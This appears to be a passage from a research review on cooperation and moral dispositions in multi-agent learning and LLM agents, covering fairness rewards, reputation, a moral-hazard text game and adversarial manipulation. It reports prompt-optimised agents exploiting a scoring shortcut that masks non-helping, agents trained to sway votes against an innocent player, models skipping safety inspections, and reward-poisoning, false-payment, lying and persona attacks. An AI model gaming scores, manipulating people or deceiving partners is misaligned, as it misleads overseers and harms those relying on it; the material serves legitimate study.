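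Peysakhovich and Lerer proved two long-run guarantees for games in which average rewards do not depend on the starting position. If the partner cooperates, both players eventually earn the cooperative average. If the partner keeps the agent's average below the threshold, the partner eventually earns no more than it would from mutual defection. The second guarantee does not cover a partner that takes a little extra but leaves the agent just above the threshold. A partner can restore cooperation sooner by giving the agent extra reward.

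In Fishery, the agents cooperated with cooperators and with each other, and quickly stopped defectors from fully exploiting them. The researchers also tested the agents in a version of the video game Pong in which the player who scores gains 1 point and the other loses 2. Players cooperate by hitting the ball gently back and forth. In a risky version, the player who concedes has a 10% chance of losing 20 points and otherwise loses nothing, so the average loss is still 2.

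The table shows how much less each strategy earned against a defector than another defector would have, and how much more its partner earned by cooperating instead of defecting.

| Strategy | Cost of meeting a defector, ordinary Pong | Partner's gain from cooperating, ordinary Pong | Cost of meeting a defector, risky Pong | Partner's gain from cooperating, risky Pong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 18.4 | −12.3 | 23.6 | −12.8 |
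| amTFT | 5.2 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 2.5 |
| Judge by own rewards | 4.6 | 3.3 | 12.2 | −5.7 |

In ordinary Pong, judging the partner by rewards worked as well as amTFT and needed less computation. In risky Pong, it left the agent open to exploitation, and its partner did better by defecting. In about 35% of cases, a defector can score ten times without the agent losing anything, so the agent may not notice the defection for a long time. amTFT can respond before any loss because it sees the partner's moves and estimates their expected effects.

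An agent that looks only at its own rewards cannot tell whether its partner defected or was just unlucky, because both lower its rewards. Peysakhovich and Lerer illustrate this with an experiment in which one person divides money by choosing one of two dice. One die usually gives an even split and the other rarely does. If the first die gives an uneven split, an agent that judges by results treats the person as a defector, even though the person chose the fairer die. The researchers note that human subjects also rely heavily on the outcome, and suggest that agents will need to combine evidence about results with evidence about intentions.

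### What each moral reward has to observe

Moral rewards also depend on information. Their formulas determine what the training program has to know.

| Reward | Needed to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Utilitarian, equality or lowest payoff | every player's payoff |
| Inequity aversion or target angle in a grid world | every player's rewards over time |
| Norm against betraying a cooperator | the agent's own move and its partner's previous move |
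| Kindness | the agent's own move |

The program can work out the payoffs from the moves in a matrix game, but in Harvest it would need information about who picked apples all over the map. The norm against betraying a cooperator is easy to apply in a matrix game because it requires remembering only one move. In a grid world, somebody first has to decide whether a long series of movements counts as cooperation.

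An agent may need less information once deployed than its designer needs to train it. A simulator can supply everyone's payoffs during training, and the trained policy can then run without calculating any reward. For example, the utilitarian agents that Tennant and colleagues trained in pairs saw only the previous moves when choosing their own. An agent that judges by results needs its partner's rewards to learn the cooperative policy, but afterwards it needs only its own rewards and the thresholds.

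Some agents need information about others even after training. A policy cannot respond to something it does not observe, which is why Yoshida and Man's agents shared food indiscriminately when they could not see their partner's hunger. A policy that takes other players' rewards as an input, as in Hughes and colleagues' experiments, also needs those rewards when it is used. An agent that keeps learning from a fairness reward after its release needs them too.

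Accurate information in training can also teach an agent to allow for its own errors. Suppose partners cooperate in 90% of rounds and the agent misreads 5% of moves. Out of 1,000 moves, the agent will mistake 45 acts of cooperation for defections and correctly identify 95 real defections, so about a third of the defections it sees are actually cooperation.

If the training program uses the true moves to apply a 5-point penalty for betraying a cooperator, an agent that defects after an apparent defection loses an average of 1.6 points to the penalty. Defecting gains it only 1 point in the game, so in a single round it does better to cooperate. If the program relied on the agent's own readings, it would apply no penalty in these cases, and the agent would do better to defect. Cooperating with apparent defectors protects innocent partners, but it also means cooperating with real defectors.

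### Fairness between unequal agents

Even complete information about rewards can mislead an agent if some players can earn more than others. Demir and colleagues created unequal versions of two games, Coins with two players and Harvest with ten.

| Game | Difference between agents |
|---|---|
| Coins, unequal rewards | one agent earns 1.5 points per coin and the other 0.5 |
| Coins, unequal effects | when one agent takes the other's coin, only its own coins appear for the next 25 steps |
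| Harvest, unequal rewards | five agents earn 1.5 points per apple and five earn 0.5 |
| Harvest, unequal effects | five agents have a wider beam for removing others from play |

In the first version of Coins, the losses are unequal too. The richer agent loses 3 points when the poorer one takes its coin, and the poorer agent loses 1 point when the richer one takes its coin.

In Coins with unequal rewards, selfish agents, trained on the game reward alone, took coins of both colours and earned average returns near zero. Training with inequity aversion produced some cooperation, though the richer agent still had trouble learning to cooperate. Training with a 45° target for dividing rewards helped only a little.

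The fairness rewards had worse side effects in Harvest. A poorer agent has to pick three apples to earn what a richer agent earns from one, so it falls behind even if everyone behaves the same way. With inequity aversion, the poorer agents received such large penalties for falling behind that they stopped moving, and the richer ones collected the remaining apples. With the 45° target, the poorer agents attacked the richer ones, and each hit reduced the difference in rewards that the training penalised. Both groups fired about equally often, but the richer agents spent more time out of play, which suggests that the poorer ones were aiming at them.

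Demir and colleagues made three changes. First, they compared each agent's results with its own range instead of comparing raw rewards:

normalised total = (current total − lowest so far) / (highest so far − lowest so far)

The totals are running sums in which older rewards count for less. If a poorer agent's total has ranged from 0 to 4 and is now 3, its normalised total is 0.75. A richer agent whose total has ranged from 0 to 12 and is now 9 also gets 0.75, so the formula gives zero unfairness between them.

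The second change gave each agent its own weight on the fairness term, so that agents with more influence on the world could have a stronger incentive to behave prosocially. The designer has to choose these weights.

The third change deals with limited vision. Each agent keeps an estimate of every other agent's normalised total and records when it was last updated. It updates the estimate directly for any agent it can see. For an agent out of sight, it copies the most recent estimate held by the agents it can see. If B last saw D at step 40 and C last saw D at step 55, an agent that can see B and C but not D takes C's estimate.

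With all three changes, both agents in Coins with unequal rewards learned to collect only their own coins. In Harvest with unequal rewards, the poorer agents remained active and no longer singled out the richer ones, and the apples lasted longer than under the original 45° target. In the versions with unequal effects, agents using the new methods learned to cooperate faster in Coins, and the differences between the two groups in Harvest were smaller. The researchers report that sharing information locally worked as well as giving every agent full access. The main experiments combined the three changes, so they do not show how much each one contributed.

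Normalisation also builds in a debatable idea of fairness, that a gap between rich and poor agents is acceptable if each does well by the standards of its own history. An agent that has always earned little can therefore appear well off. For example, an agent whose total has never exceeded 1 gets the highest possible score when its total is 1.

The sharing procedure does not check whether reports are true. An agent could claim a low total to make others feel guilty, or put a recent timestamp on a false estimate so that others would copy it. Leaving reports unchecked is harmless in a simulation that supplies the true numbers, but not among agents that have different owners and keep learning from one another's reports.

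### Reputation with missing or mistaken information

Agents that rarely meet the same partner twice can rely on reputation, which also depends on what others observe and report. Geng and colleagues analysed image scoring, a rule that gives an agent a good reputation if it cooperated last time and a bad one if it defected. In their model, an agent sees its partner's reputation with probability q and otherwise assumes it is good.

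As before, b is the benefit of a partner's cooperation (3 in the usual game) and c is the cost of cooperating (1). An agent that defects saves c now. With probability q, its next partner sees the bad reputation and withholds b. Cooperation is therefore stable only if

γ × q > c/b

where γ is the discount factor. If γ is 0.9, agents have to see reputations at least 37% of the time, and if they see them less than a third of the time, no amount of patience is enough.

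This result assumes that agents always defect against partners with a bad reputation and learn only how to treat the others. Under image scoring, punishing a defector damages the punisher's reputation, so agents free to choose might not punish defectors. *Social norms and group-bounded indirect reciprocity* cites earlier findings that image scoring fails to sustain cooperation when agents sometimes make mistakes.

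A rule called stern judging avoids this problem by giving a good reputation to agents that cooperate with good partners or defect against bad ones. In *Reputation As a New Route to Cooperation in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Chiva Gil (2026) trained populations of 500 learners under different reputation rules. They learned to cooperate under stern judging but ended in mutual defection under image scoring. However, a central system assigned the reputations, and every agent saw them correctly. Chiva Gil leaves noisy and dishonest gossip to future work.

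Errors do more damage when agents form their own opinions of each other. Suppose B misreads one of D's moves and decides that D is bad, while A still thinks D is good. B then defects against D and considers this justified. A sees B defect against a good agent and decides that B is bad. Anyone who shares B's opinion of D still thinks B is good, so one misreading has caused disagreement about two agents. *The evolution of indirect reciprocity under action and assessment generosity* reports that the "leading eight", a group of rules that sustain cooperation when reputations are public, become less effective for this reason when judgements are private and noisy.

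Missing information may do less harm than mistaken information. *Local stability of cooperation in a continuous model of indirect reciprocity* replaces the labels "good" and "bad" with graded reputations. In that model, seeing fewer interactions mainly affects how opinions settle and does not change the overall conclusion about when cooperation is stable. Geng and colleagues' model, by contrast, has a strict limit on q, so the importance of missing information depends partly on how agents record reputations.

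### When shared ignorance helps

Agents can sometimes do better with less information. In *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, Barfuss and Mann (2021) studied two learners that played either a Prisoner's Dilemma or a Stag Hunt in each round, with equal probability. Each agent received a signal about which game it was in. The researchers varied how often the signal was wrong, from never to half the time, at which point it carried no information.

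With perfect signals, the agents always defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma and usually cooperated in the Stag Hunt. Slightly unreliable signals lowered their rewards, because the agents sometimes mistook a Stag Hunt for a Prisoner's Dilemma and defected. But with very unreliable signals, cooperating in both games became a stable outcome, and it gave the agents higher rewards than they had received with perfect signals.

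A simple example shows why. Suppose that defecting against a cooperator gains 1 point in the Prisoner's Dilemma and loses 2 in the Stag Hunt. If the signal is wrong with probability ν, an agent that sees the signal for a Prisoner's Dilemma can expect to gain

(1 − ν) × 1 − ν × 2 = 1 − 3ν

by defecting. When ν is above 1/3, this is negative, and the agent does better to cooperate. It no longer trusts the signal enough to risk defecting in a Stag Hunt. Mutual defection also remains stable, because cooperating with a defector is a mistake in both games. Whether the agents end up cooperating therefore depends on how they start.

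The benefit disappears if only one agent is poorly informed. Barfuss and Mann found that the poorly informed agent learned to cooperate in both games, while the better-informed agent cooperated in the Stag Hunt but defected in the Prisoner's Dilemma, earning more than it would have from mutual cooperation. Each agent therefore has a reason to find out which game it is playing, and the researchers suggest that an outside authority might have to control the flow of information. The benefit also requires a mixture of games, since an agent that knows it is always in a single-round Prisoner's Dilemma gains by defecting.

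## Will an agent pay to help when its effort is hidden?

An agent that helps others often puts in all the effort but receives only part of the benefit. If others can't see that effort, as can happen with cleaning in the game Cleanup, they can't reciprocate, and the agent may do better not to help. Economists call this problem moral hazard.

Suppose two agents share their group's output equally, and one of them can give up 6 points to do extra work that adds 10 points to the output. The group would gain 4 points overall, but the agent would get back only 5 and end up 1 point worse off. It would need a share above 60% to gain from the work. If the other agent faces the same choice, it also needs more than 60%, and no division of the output can give them both that much. The economist Bengt Holmström proved in 1982 that if effort is hidden and a team divides exactly what it produces, no rule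 for dividing the output will generally lead everyone to make the effort that is best for the group. To get that effort, the team needs another measure, such as monitoring or penalties.

*Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models* (Malenfant, 2026) builds a text game to test whether language models will pay to protect a partner when their effort is hidden.

### The Dialogue Moral Hazard Game

In the basic version, two agents each have a case with four options. An agent can see the value of each option in its own case, but one option is secretly unsafe, and only the other agent can find out which. One of Malenfant's examples looks like this:

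| | A | B | C | D | Unsafe option | Best safe option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent 1's case | 13 | 6 | 8 | 2 | A | C |
| Agent 2's case | 10 | 5 | 11 | 7 | C | A |

After the agents have read their cases, the game has three stages.

1. **Work.** Each agent chooses between two actions. It can answer an easy question, such as which of its options has the lowest value, and earn 0.35. Or it can give up that reward and pay 0.10 to learn which option is unsafe in the other agent's case.
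2. **Warning.** An agent that paid can post an anonymous note about the danger on a public board.
3. **Choice.** Each agent reads the board and picks an option in its own case.

An agent earns 0.15 if it picks its best safe option, and another 0.50 if both agents do. In the example, both agents pay for the information and post correct warnings, so Agent 1 avoids A and picks C, while Agent 2 avoids C and picks A. Each earns 0.15 + 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.55.

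The next table assumes that agents pass on and follow warnings correctly, and that an agent without a warning picks the unsafe option. "Helping" means paying for the information and passing it on.

| | Cost of 0.10 | Cost of 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| Both help | 0.55 each | 0.45 each |
| Only one helps | helper −0.10, other 0.50 | helper −0.20, other 0.50 |
| Neither helps | 0.35 each | 0.35 each |

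At a cost of 0.10, the game is a Stag Hunt that requires a lot of trust, because an agent gains by helping only if its partner is more than 90% likely to help too.

At a cost of 0.20, the game becomes a Prisoner's Dilemma. If its partner helps, an agent earns 0.45 by helping and 0.50 by not helping, so helping lowers its payoff by 0.05. But its help raises the partner's payoff from −0.20 to 0.45, so together they gain 0.60. The same conflict exists at any cost between 0.15 and 0.30. Above 0.30, both agents are better off if neither helps.

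### Who helps at a loss?

To isolate this choice, Malenfant paired each model with a scripted partner that always helped and always followed warnings. Team success was worth 1 point in total, and Malenfant varied the model's share of that point, α. The model earned the 0.15 for its own choice whatever it did, so it had to compare

- helping: α − cost
- not helping: 0.35

Helping therefore benefits the agent only if its share, α, is greater than 0.35 + cost. With a cost of 0.20, the share must be above 0.55, so an equal share of 0.50 is 0.05 too low. Changing α does not change the group's total gain, so an agent that maximised only that total would help at any share.

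Five models each made 3,015 decisions, covering 67 combinations of share and cost. The table shows how often they helped.

| Model | Helping lowers its payoff | Helping makes no difference | Helping raises its payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 68.9% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 2.7% | 99.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 46.3% | 100% | 100% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 70.2% | 79.3% | 99.5% |
| Fable 5 | 97.9% | 100% | 100% |

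GPT-5.6 Sol began to help at almost exactly the predicted share, with an average error of 0.013. Claude Opus 4.8's average error was also small (0.030), but this covers only its behaviour near the threshold. Opus helped in 14.8% of cases where it would lose 0.05 by helping, and in about 59% of cases where it would lose more.

Misreading the payoffs does not explain why the models differed. The prompts displayed the payoffs, and when Malenfant asked separately which action would pay more, four models were always right and Nemotron was right 99.7% of the time. Fable's explanations typically acknowledged that helping paid less, and in one case it refused to "trade safety of the linked case for a tiny private gain". Opus gave similar reasons when it helped at a loss. These explanations may not reveal what caused a choice, but they show that the model had noticed the loss.

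The prompts also told the models to pursue their private payoff, so Sol may have been following instructions and might be less selfish without them. Fable helped despite the instruction, which is stronger evidence that it is disposed to protect others than helping in a neutral setting would be. The game ended after the agents chose, so the partner could not have repaid the help even if it had known about it.

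### The same models without a script

In the full game, two copies of the same model played each other and had to complete every stage themselves. The table compares how often they paid for the information in this game with how often they paid for it when the partner was scripted and helping would cost 0.05.

| Model | Scripted partner, loss of 0.05 | Full game, no cost | Full game, cost of 0.20 | Full game, cost of 0.40 |
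|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 100% | 77.8% | 4.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 14.8% | 100% | 53.3% | 13.3% |
| Fable 5 | 99.8% | 55.6% | 1.1% | 0% |
| Muse Spark 1.1 | 66.9% | 76.7% | 53.3% | 3.3% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 48.9% | 31.1% | 24.4% |

When helping costs 0.20 in the full game, an agent loses 0.05 by helping a partner that helps, the same loss as with a scripted partner. Yet Sol and Fable nearly reversed their behaviour between the two settings. Sol never helped the scripted partner at that loss, but it usually helped in the full game and stopped only when the cost rose above about 0.30, where the pair no longer gains from helping. Fable nearly always helped the scripted partner but almost never helped a copy of itself in the full game.

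Malenfant's experiments do not explain the reversal. Fable may have responded to how certain the outcome was. With the scripted partner, refusing to help was sure to lead to an unsafe choice and helping was sure to prevent it. In the full game, a warning achieves nothing if the partner ignores it, and the team reward also depends on the partner's help.

Fable's pairs never achieved team success at any cost level. Even when the information was free, only 5.6% of its agents received a correct warning and then made the right choice, and about half broke the required format at some stage. As the cost rose, the proportion of agents that correctly took the 0.35 reward instead of helping rose from 42.2% to 100%, so formatting errors don't explain the fall in helping. Muse's fall in helping is harder to separate from its formatting errors, because the proportion of its agents that kept to the format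 fell from 72.2% to 3.3% as the cost rose, and none of them earned the 0.35.

Larger groups made helping riskier. Malenfant arranged the agents in a ring, so that each could warn only the next one, and paid the team reward only if every agent chose correctly. With ten agents and a helping cost of 0.10, an agent gains from helping only if each of the other nine is almost 99% likely to help. Opus helped 90% of the time in pairs but 14.7% in groups of ten. Sol still helped 96% of the time in groups of ten, and 68.9% of its groups succeeded, close to the 66.5% expected if each agent independently had a 96% chance of choosing correctly.

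### A team can succeed without anyone helping

Malenfant then tried to improve the models' play with GEPA, in which a language model reviews records of its past games and their scores and rewrites its own instructions. Muse's team success rose from 22.2% to 100%, while the proportion of its agents that paid for information fell from 51.1% to 0.3%.

The agents had found that, in the standard version of the game, the unsafe option is always the one with the highest visible value, as in the example above. Nobody told the models this, but a model can work it out by reviewing many games and scores. All three prompts that Malenfant optimised for Muse included the instruction to treat the top option as unsafe and pick the second.

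The scoring strongly favours this shortcut. Two agents that use the clue earn 0.35 + 0.15 + 0.50 = 1.00 each, compared with 0.55 each for two agents that help each other, because they keep the reward for the easy question and have nothing deducted.

Malenfant tested the finished prompts in two altered versions of the game. When the unsafe option no longer depended on value, Muse's team success fell to 12.5%. When the lowest-valued option was always unsafe, it fell to 0%, because the agents skipped the top option even though it was now safe. With its original prompt, Muse succeeded in 89.1% of games in the first version and 100% in the second, so it was capable of playing both.

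Opus also reached 100% with each of three optimised prompts. One told the agents to pay for the information every time, and it kept working in both altered games. The other two relied on the clue and failed just as Muse's did. The same model and reward had produced either helping or a shortcut, and the difference did not show in team success in the original game.

Using the clue was not selfish in the original game, because nobody was harmed and the agents avoided needless effort. But a designer who sees only the score may conclude that the agents have learned to warn each other, and rely on them where the clue is wrong.

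### Paying for help that makes a difference

Malenfant's alternative, CREDIT, still uses GEPA to write new instructions but scores them differently. For each training game, it creates four versions that look identical to the agents but have different unsafe options, so a rule based on visible values cannot solve all four.

CREDIT also replays each game with and without the payment for information. The value of paying is

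value = score with payment − best score without it

An agent earns credit only if it pays in all four versions and the value is positive in each. The credit equals the lowest of the four values, so a large gain in one version cannot make up for a loss in another.

An agent that pays for information gains nothing if it then writes the wrong warning or its partner ignores the warning. CREDIT therefore trains three skills separately before combining them: deciding when to pay, writing the warning, and following it. While the agents learn when to pay, for example, the program supplies correct warnings and a partner that follows them.

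Muse and Opus then paid for information, passed it on and succeeded as a team every time, in the original game and in both altered versions. Smaller models improved less. OLMo-7B teams succeeded 42.2% of the time in the original game, compared with 2.9% under ordinary GEPA. Their agents paid for information 99% of the time, but many warnings did not lead to the right choice.

The results also show that CREDIT taught Opus and Muse to help whether or not their partner needed it, which is a weakness. In the version where the lowest-valued option is unsafe, an agent can safely pick its top option without a warning. Opus still paid for the information in every such game, and doing so never improved the score. Muse also paid every time, and this improved the score in only 7.3% of cases.

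The credit formula may also have contributed little to Opus's success. In some versions, an unwarned partner picks the right option by luck, and the group then scores more without the payment, so the lowest of the four values is negative and the agent earns no credit. None of the three Opus prompts earned any of this credit in the final validation games. They reached the score needed to finish training through correct formatting, warnings and choices.

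CREDIT also requires a designer who knows the hidden facts during training and can replay each game with a different choice. A simulator makes this possible, but records of real work rarely show what would have happened if an agent had not helped.

### Training teammates in hidden-role games

A team's result can be a poor guide to what each member contributed, even when no one is tempted to shirk. Zhang, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models*, studied this problem in games such as Werewolf and Avalon, where players receive secret roles on opposing sides, discuss their suspicions in public and vote. An agent may argue well and still lose because its teammates vote badly, or win despite arguing badly.

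The researchers first trained one agent while keeping the other players fixed, and rewarded it only when its side won. Training was usually unstable. In Werewolf, the agent's win rate reached 88% but fell back to about 38% by the end. Only the Assassin in Avalon, who can win the game by correctly naming one particular opponent, improved steadily, probably because its reward depended largely on a single judgement.

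Rewards for specific skills worked better. One reward, for working out the other players' hidden roles or teams, raised a small Qwen model's accuracy at this task in Avalon from about 55% to 78%. Another was for moving other players' votes in an intended direction. The researchers then combined the two kinds of reward and trained all the players on one side together. In nine-player Werewolf, that side's win rate rose from about 10% to at least 95%, although winning was not part of the reward. It also won between 72% and 96% of its games against nine models, including several it had not trained against.

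Being persuasive helps a team only if the agent knows whom to accuse. In a test without any training, Zhang and colleagues told the players on the good side to plan how to influence others. For Qwen3-4B, this instruction cut the side's win rate from 21% to 12%. When the players also had to write down who they thought was guilty, the win rate rose to 34%.

The reward for influence does not depend on honesty. In one experiment, the trained agent played a secret ally of the werewolf and earned reward by turning votes against an innocent player. The researchers warn that people could use the same training to manipulate others. But in Malenfant's game, an agent gains nothing from a false warning.

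Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that agents that succeed against language models may not succeed with people. They report that evaluators who did not know which games came from trained agents rated those games 2.52 out of 5 overall, compared with 1.43 for the others. They attribute the ratings to invited human participants, but they also describe a check for overlap between the evaluator and one of the opposing models, which suggests that a language model supplied at least some of the ratings.

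### Do language models avoid inconvenient knowledge?

An agent in Malenfant's game has to give something up to learn about a danger to its partner. People sometimes turn down this kind of information even when it is free. In a standard experiment, a person chooses between two ways of dividing money, knowing which one pays them more but not how each affects the other person. When offered that information, many decline it and then take the option that pays them more. Psychologists and economists call this strategic ignorance, because not knowing makes a selfish choice easier to excuse.

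Part of the effect is due to inertia. *Strategic Ignorance and the Robustness of Social Preferences* reports that 45% of participants stayed ignorant of the other person's payoff when they had to click to learn it, compared with 25% when they had to click either way and 3% when they had to click to remain ignorant.

Hua (2026), in *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, planned a direct test of whether language models do the same. The model would play the standard game and a control version in which all the money goes to the model, so that the hidden information has no moral significance. Hua would count the result as strategic ignorance only if two things happened:

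- the model looked at the hidden payoffs less often when another person's money was at stake than in the control version;
- it chose selfishly more often when the payoffs were hidden than when it had to see them.

The control version matters because a model might skip the information out of habit or because it misunderstood the task. Hua predicted that the model would not show the pattern, reasoning that people avoid such information to protect their self-image and that a model has no self-image to protect. Confirming this prediction would only weakly support that view, since a model could also look every time because looking is free. When Hua last updated the registration, in April 2026, the study was still in development and had no published results.

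*Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?* (Tafveez, 2026) describes the closest completed test, which concerns safety checks. Four models decided whether to launch a system, for example in healthcare or fraud detection. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failed launch lost 150 and cancelling earned 0. Before deciding, the model could inspect evidence about a possible fault.

In one experiment, Tafveez varied whether models lost 60 points for inspecting, and whether they had to deal with any fault they found. If models avoided unwelcome duties, they should have inspected less often when they had this obligation.

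| Condition | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Claude Opus 4.8 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no obligation | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Free, obligation that might cancel the launch | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |
| Costs 60, no obligation | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Costs 60, obligation that might cancel the launch | 55% | little change | 96% | little change |

Cost had by far the largest effect. When inspection was expensive, an obligation made GPT-5.5 and Opus inspect more often, which is the opposite of strategic ignorance. Tafveez suggests the obligation may have made inspection look like a required procedure.

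Skipping an expensive inspection can be reasonable. If every undetected fault causes a failure, inspecting avoids an average loss of 150 points times the probability of a fault, so a 60-point inspection is worthwhile only if that probability is above 40%. But the models responded less to probability than they should have by this calculation. In the main experiment, which covered a range of inspection costs, raising the probability from 10% to 70% increased inspection by only 13 to 21 percentage points in the three models that did not already inspect nearly every time.

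Unlike the people in the human experiments, the model is not dividing money with anyone. Tafveez also chose some of the 50 scenarios because the models had often skipped inspection in them, so the percentages do not measure how often models would skip it in general.

Of the models, o3 came closest to the human pattern. When inspection was free, the obligation cut its inspection rate from 100% to 40%. Most of that drop came from the threat to the launch, since the rate was 86% when o3 would have to fix a fault but the launch could not be cancelled. In a separate test, Tafveez removed the obligation in cases where a model had skipped inspection. o3 then chose to inspect in 64% of its cases, compared with 8% for Sonnet and none of 23 for GPT-5.5.

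## Can an adversary undo a trained moral disposition?

Unlike a partner that exploits an agent through ordinary play, an adversary can corrupt the agent's rewards, send it false messages or tell it to adopt a different persona. The damage from corrupted rewards can outlast the attack, while false messages and personas affect the agent only while they are in its input.

### When agents can pay one another

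Some training methods let agents reward each other. In *Learning to Incentivize Other Learning Agents* (2020), each agent learns when to send payments, and every agent learns from

reward = game reward + payments received

Payments can make cooperation worthwhile. In the game Escape Room, a robot earns 10 points for leaving through a door, but the door opens only if enough other robots pull a lever, and each of them loses 1 point for doing so. A selfish robot has no reason to pull the lever unless the robot at the door pays it more than 1 point. But payments also let every agent change what the others learn, with no check on whether a payment is deserved. The 2020 paper left open how to stop agents from misusing them.

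Nikkhoo, Li and colleagues (2023), in *PIMbot*, tested four kinds of misuse with simulated robots.

| Manipulation | What the hostile robot did | Result in Escape Room |
|---|---|---|
| Ignoring payments | sent payments as usual but learned only from the game reward | it earned more than the others, and the group found the best solution sooner |
| False payments | paid the others 50 points whatever they did | the group's success rate collapsed |
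| Inaction | never moved | the group failed if it needed this robot |
| Reversed goal | learned to minimise its own reward | the group failed if it needed this robot |

The hostile robot gained only by ignoring payments. When it did this in a group of two, the group found the best solution in 12,500 episodes instead of 20,000, perhaps because one robot could no longer be paid to pull the lever, so the other had to. In the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the hostile robot also reached its maximum payoff, but the pair's total payoff fell.

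The other three manipulations were sabotage. Nikkhoo and colleagues say the false payments of 50 points swamp the game's own rewards, so the robots stop learning. But adding 50 to the reward for every action leaves the differences between actions unchanged. A more likely cause is that this learning method strengthens an action in proportion to the reward that follows it. If every action earns roughly 50 points, the robots reinforce whatever they happen to try.

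*The Lotus-Eater Attack* (2008) describes a related weakness in computer networks whose users stop helping others once they have all the tokens they want. An attacker that gives a user tokens fast enough can stop that user from ever helping anyone.

Spare robots protected the group when one robot did nothing or pursued reversed goals. With four robots and a lever that needed two, the three honest robots could do the whole task themselves and still succeeded. When the lever needed three, the success rate fell to zero.

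An adversary can do more damage if agents also share what they learn. *Adversarial attacks in consensus-based multi-agent reinforcement learning* (2021) analyses a network of agents that try to maximise the team's average reward and repeatedly adjust their estimates towards one another's. If one agent sends false reward information and ignores what it receives, the others' estimates gradually move towards that agent's, and the whole network ends up pursuing that agent's goal.

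### Can safer payment rules help?

One defence is to limit the size of payments. *Emergent cooperation from mutual acknowledgment exchange in multi-agent reinforcement learning* (Phan, Sommer and colleagues, 2024) uses tokens of a fixed size x. An agent sends its neighbours a token when it is doing at least as well as it expected. Each neighbour replies with +x if it is also doing well enough, counting the token, and with −x if it is not. Each agent adds only the largest token and the lowest reply it receives to its game reward, so the exchange can raise its reward by at most 2x and lower it by at most x.

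Phan and colleagues tested what happens when one agent skips some or all of this exchange. Cooperation fell in four-player Coins but stayed above the level of selfish learners, and it did not fall in twelve-player Harvest. The deviating agents only avoided penalties and did not forge tokens. The researchers also warn that if x is much larger than the game's worst penalty, an agent may learn to "bribe" the others.

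A fixed token can also become too small or too large if the game's rewards change. *MEDIATE* (Altmann, Winter and colleagues, 2024) therefore has agents agree on the token's size by consensus. This stops a single sender from choosing the size, but an agent that refuses to adjust might be able to pull the consensus toward the size it prefers.

*Dynamic Incentivized Cooperation under Changing Rewards* (Altmann, Phan et al., 2026) describes a method that doesn't use tokens. An agent that is doing well reports its latest reward to its neighbours, and each replies with its own average reward minus the reported one. The agent adds the lowest reply to its reward, and the neighbour subtracts that reply from its own. In a Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 3, 0, 4 and 1, a defector that exploits a cooperator reports 4 and gets the reply 0 − 4 = −4. The defector then learns from a reward of 0 and the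 cooperator from a reward of 4. Because this swaps their payoffs, cooperating is the better choice whatever the other player does.

This works only if the replies are honest. Suppose cooperators earn 3 each, and one of them falsely replies −10. The agent that reported its reward then learns from a reward of −7 instead of 3, although it did nothing wrong. Honest replies of 0 from everyone else don't help, because only the lowest reply counts. The paper acknowledges this weakness and leaves remedies such as random audits to future work.

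Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2022), in *Get It in Writing*, had already proposed an alternative in which agents agree in advance to binding transfers under stated conditions. An agent can then refuse harmful transfers before they start. The researchers proved that every stable outcome is best for the group if the available contracts are varied enough. The proof assumes that agents can see the full state of the game, and a contract that rewards cleaning is hard to enforce if nobody can see who cleaned.

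An agent can also learn more cautiously from rewards it does not trust. *Defense Against Reward Poisoning Attacks in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) considers an attacker that alters a single agent's rewards to make it adopt a chosen policy. The defence is to work out which true rewards could have led to the altered ones, then pick the policy with the best worst case across those possibilities. This requires assumptions about how the attacker operates.

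### False promises

An adversary that cannot change the rewards may still be able to lie. In *Byzantine Cheap Talk*, El Mir, Takáč and Lahlou (2026) had four different language models play five rounds of Stag Hunt. In each round, every player announced one word and then chose whether to hunt stag or hare. If all four hunted stag, each earned 10. Hunting hare always earned 3, and hunting stag earned 0 if anyone else hunted hare. In some games, one player always announced "stag" and then hunted hare.

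A single liar makes group success impossible under these rules, so the useful evidence is how the other agents reacted. They chose to hunt stag 98% of the time in the first round and 43% in the second. Mixtral and DeepSeek usually switched to hare for good and earned 2.42 points a round. Qwen and Llama usually kept trying to cooperate and earned 0.45. Their persistence helped nobody, because a lone stag hunter gives up 3 points without raising anyone else's payoff. The lying was also sabotage, since the liar earned 3 points a round when it could have earned 10 through joint cooperation.

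Distrust protects agents from a constant liar, but it can substantially lower their scores when the liar is less predictable. When the liar hunted hare only half the time, the others would have averaged 5 points if they had all kept hunting stag, compared with 3 for hunting hare. But by the fifth round they hunted stag only 48% of the time.

The models' reactions were also less consistent than El Mir and colleagues suggest by calling the types "stable". In four-player games, GPT-4o ended up defecting permanently in all 27 trials in which it was not the liar, but in games with five or six players, it did so in only 10 of 27.

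Cooperation could break down even when no player lied. When the researchers told players that they could see only two neighbours' messages, all four hunted stag in 5% of rounds. When the researchers hid the same messages without saying so, all four hunted stag in every round. The second prompt also left out the number of players, which may explain some of the difference. Even so, an adversary may be able to disrupt cooperation just by making agents aware that some messages are hidden from them.

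### Telling a model to be someone else

The text of a persona attack can reach an agent through a retrieved document, the output of another program or a long conversation.

Even ordinary personas change how models answer moral questions. Costa, Alves and Vicente (2025), in *Moral Susceptibility and Robustness under Persona Role-Play in Large Language Models*, gave 15 models 100 personas and a standard questionnaire with ratings from 0 to 5. Changing the persona typically shifted a rating by 0.66 points in the least affected model and 1.04 in the most affected. The models differed far more on the study's measure of "robustness", but this records only whether a model repeats its answers under the same persona, so a model that always played a cruel character consistently would score well.

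Role instructions can have the opposite of the expected effect. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, all five models cooperated more when told to be selfish than when told to be cooperative, if the payoffs were small enough.

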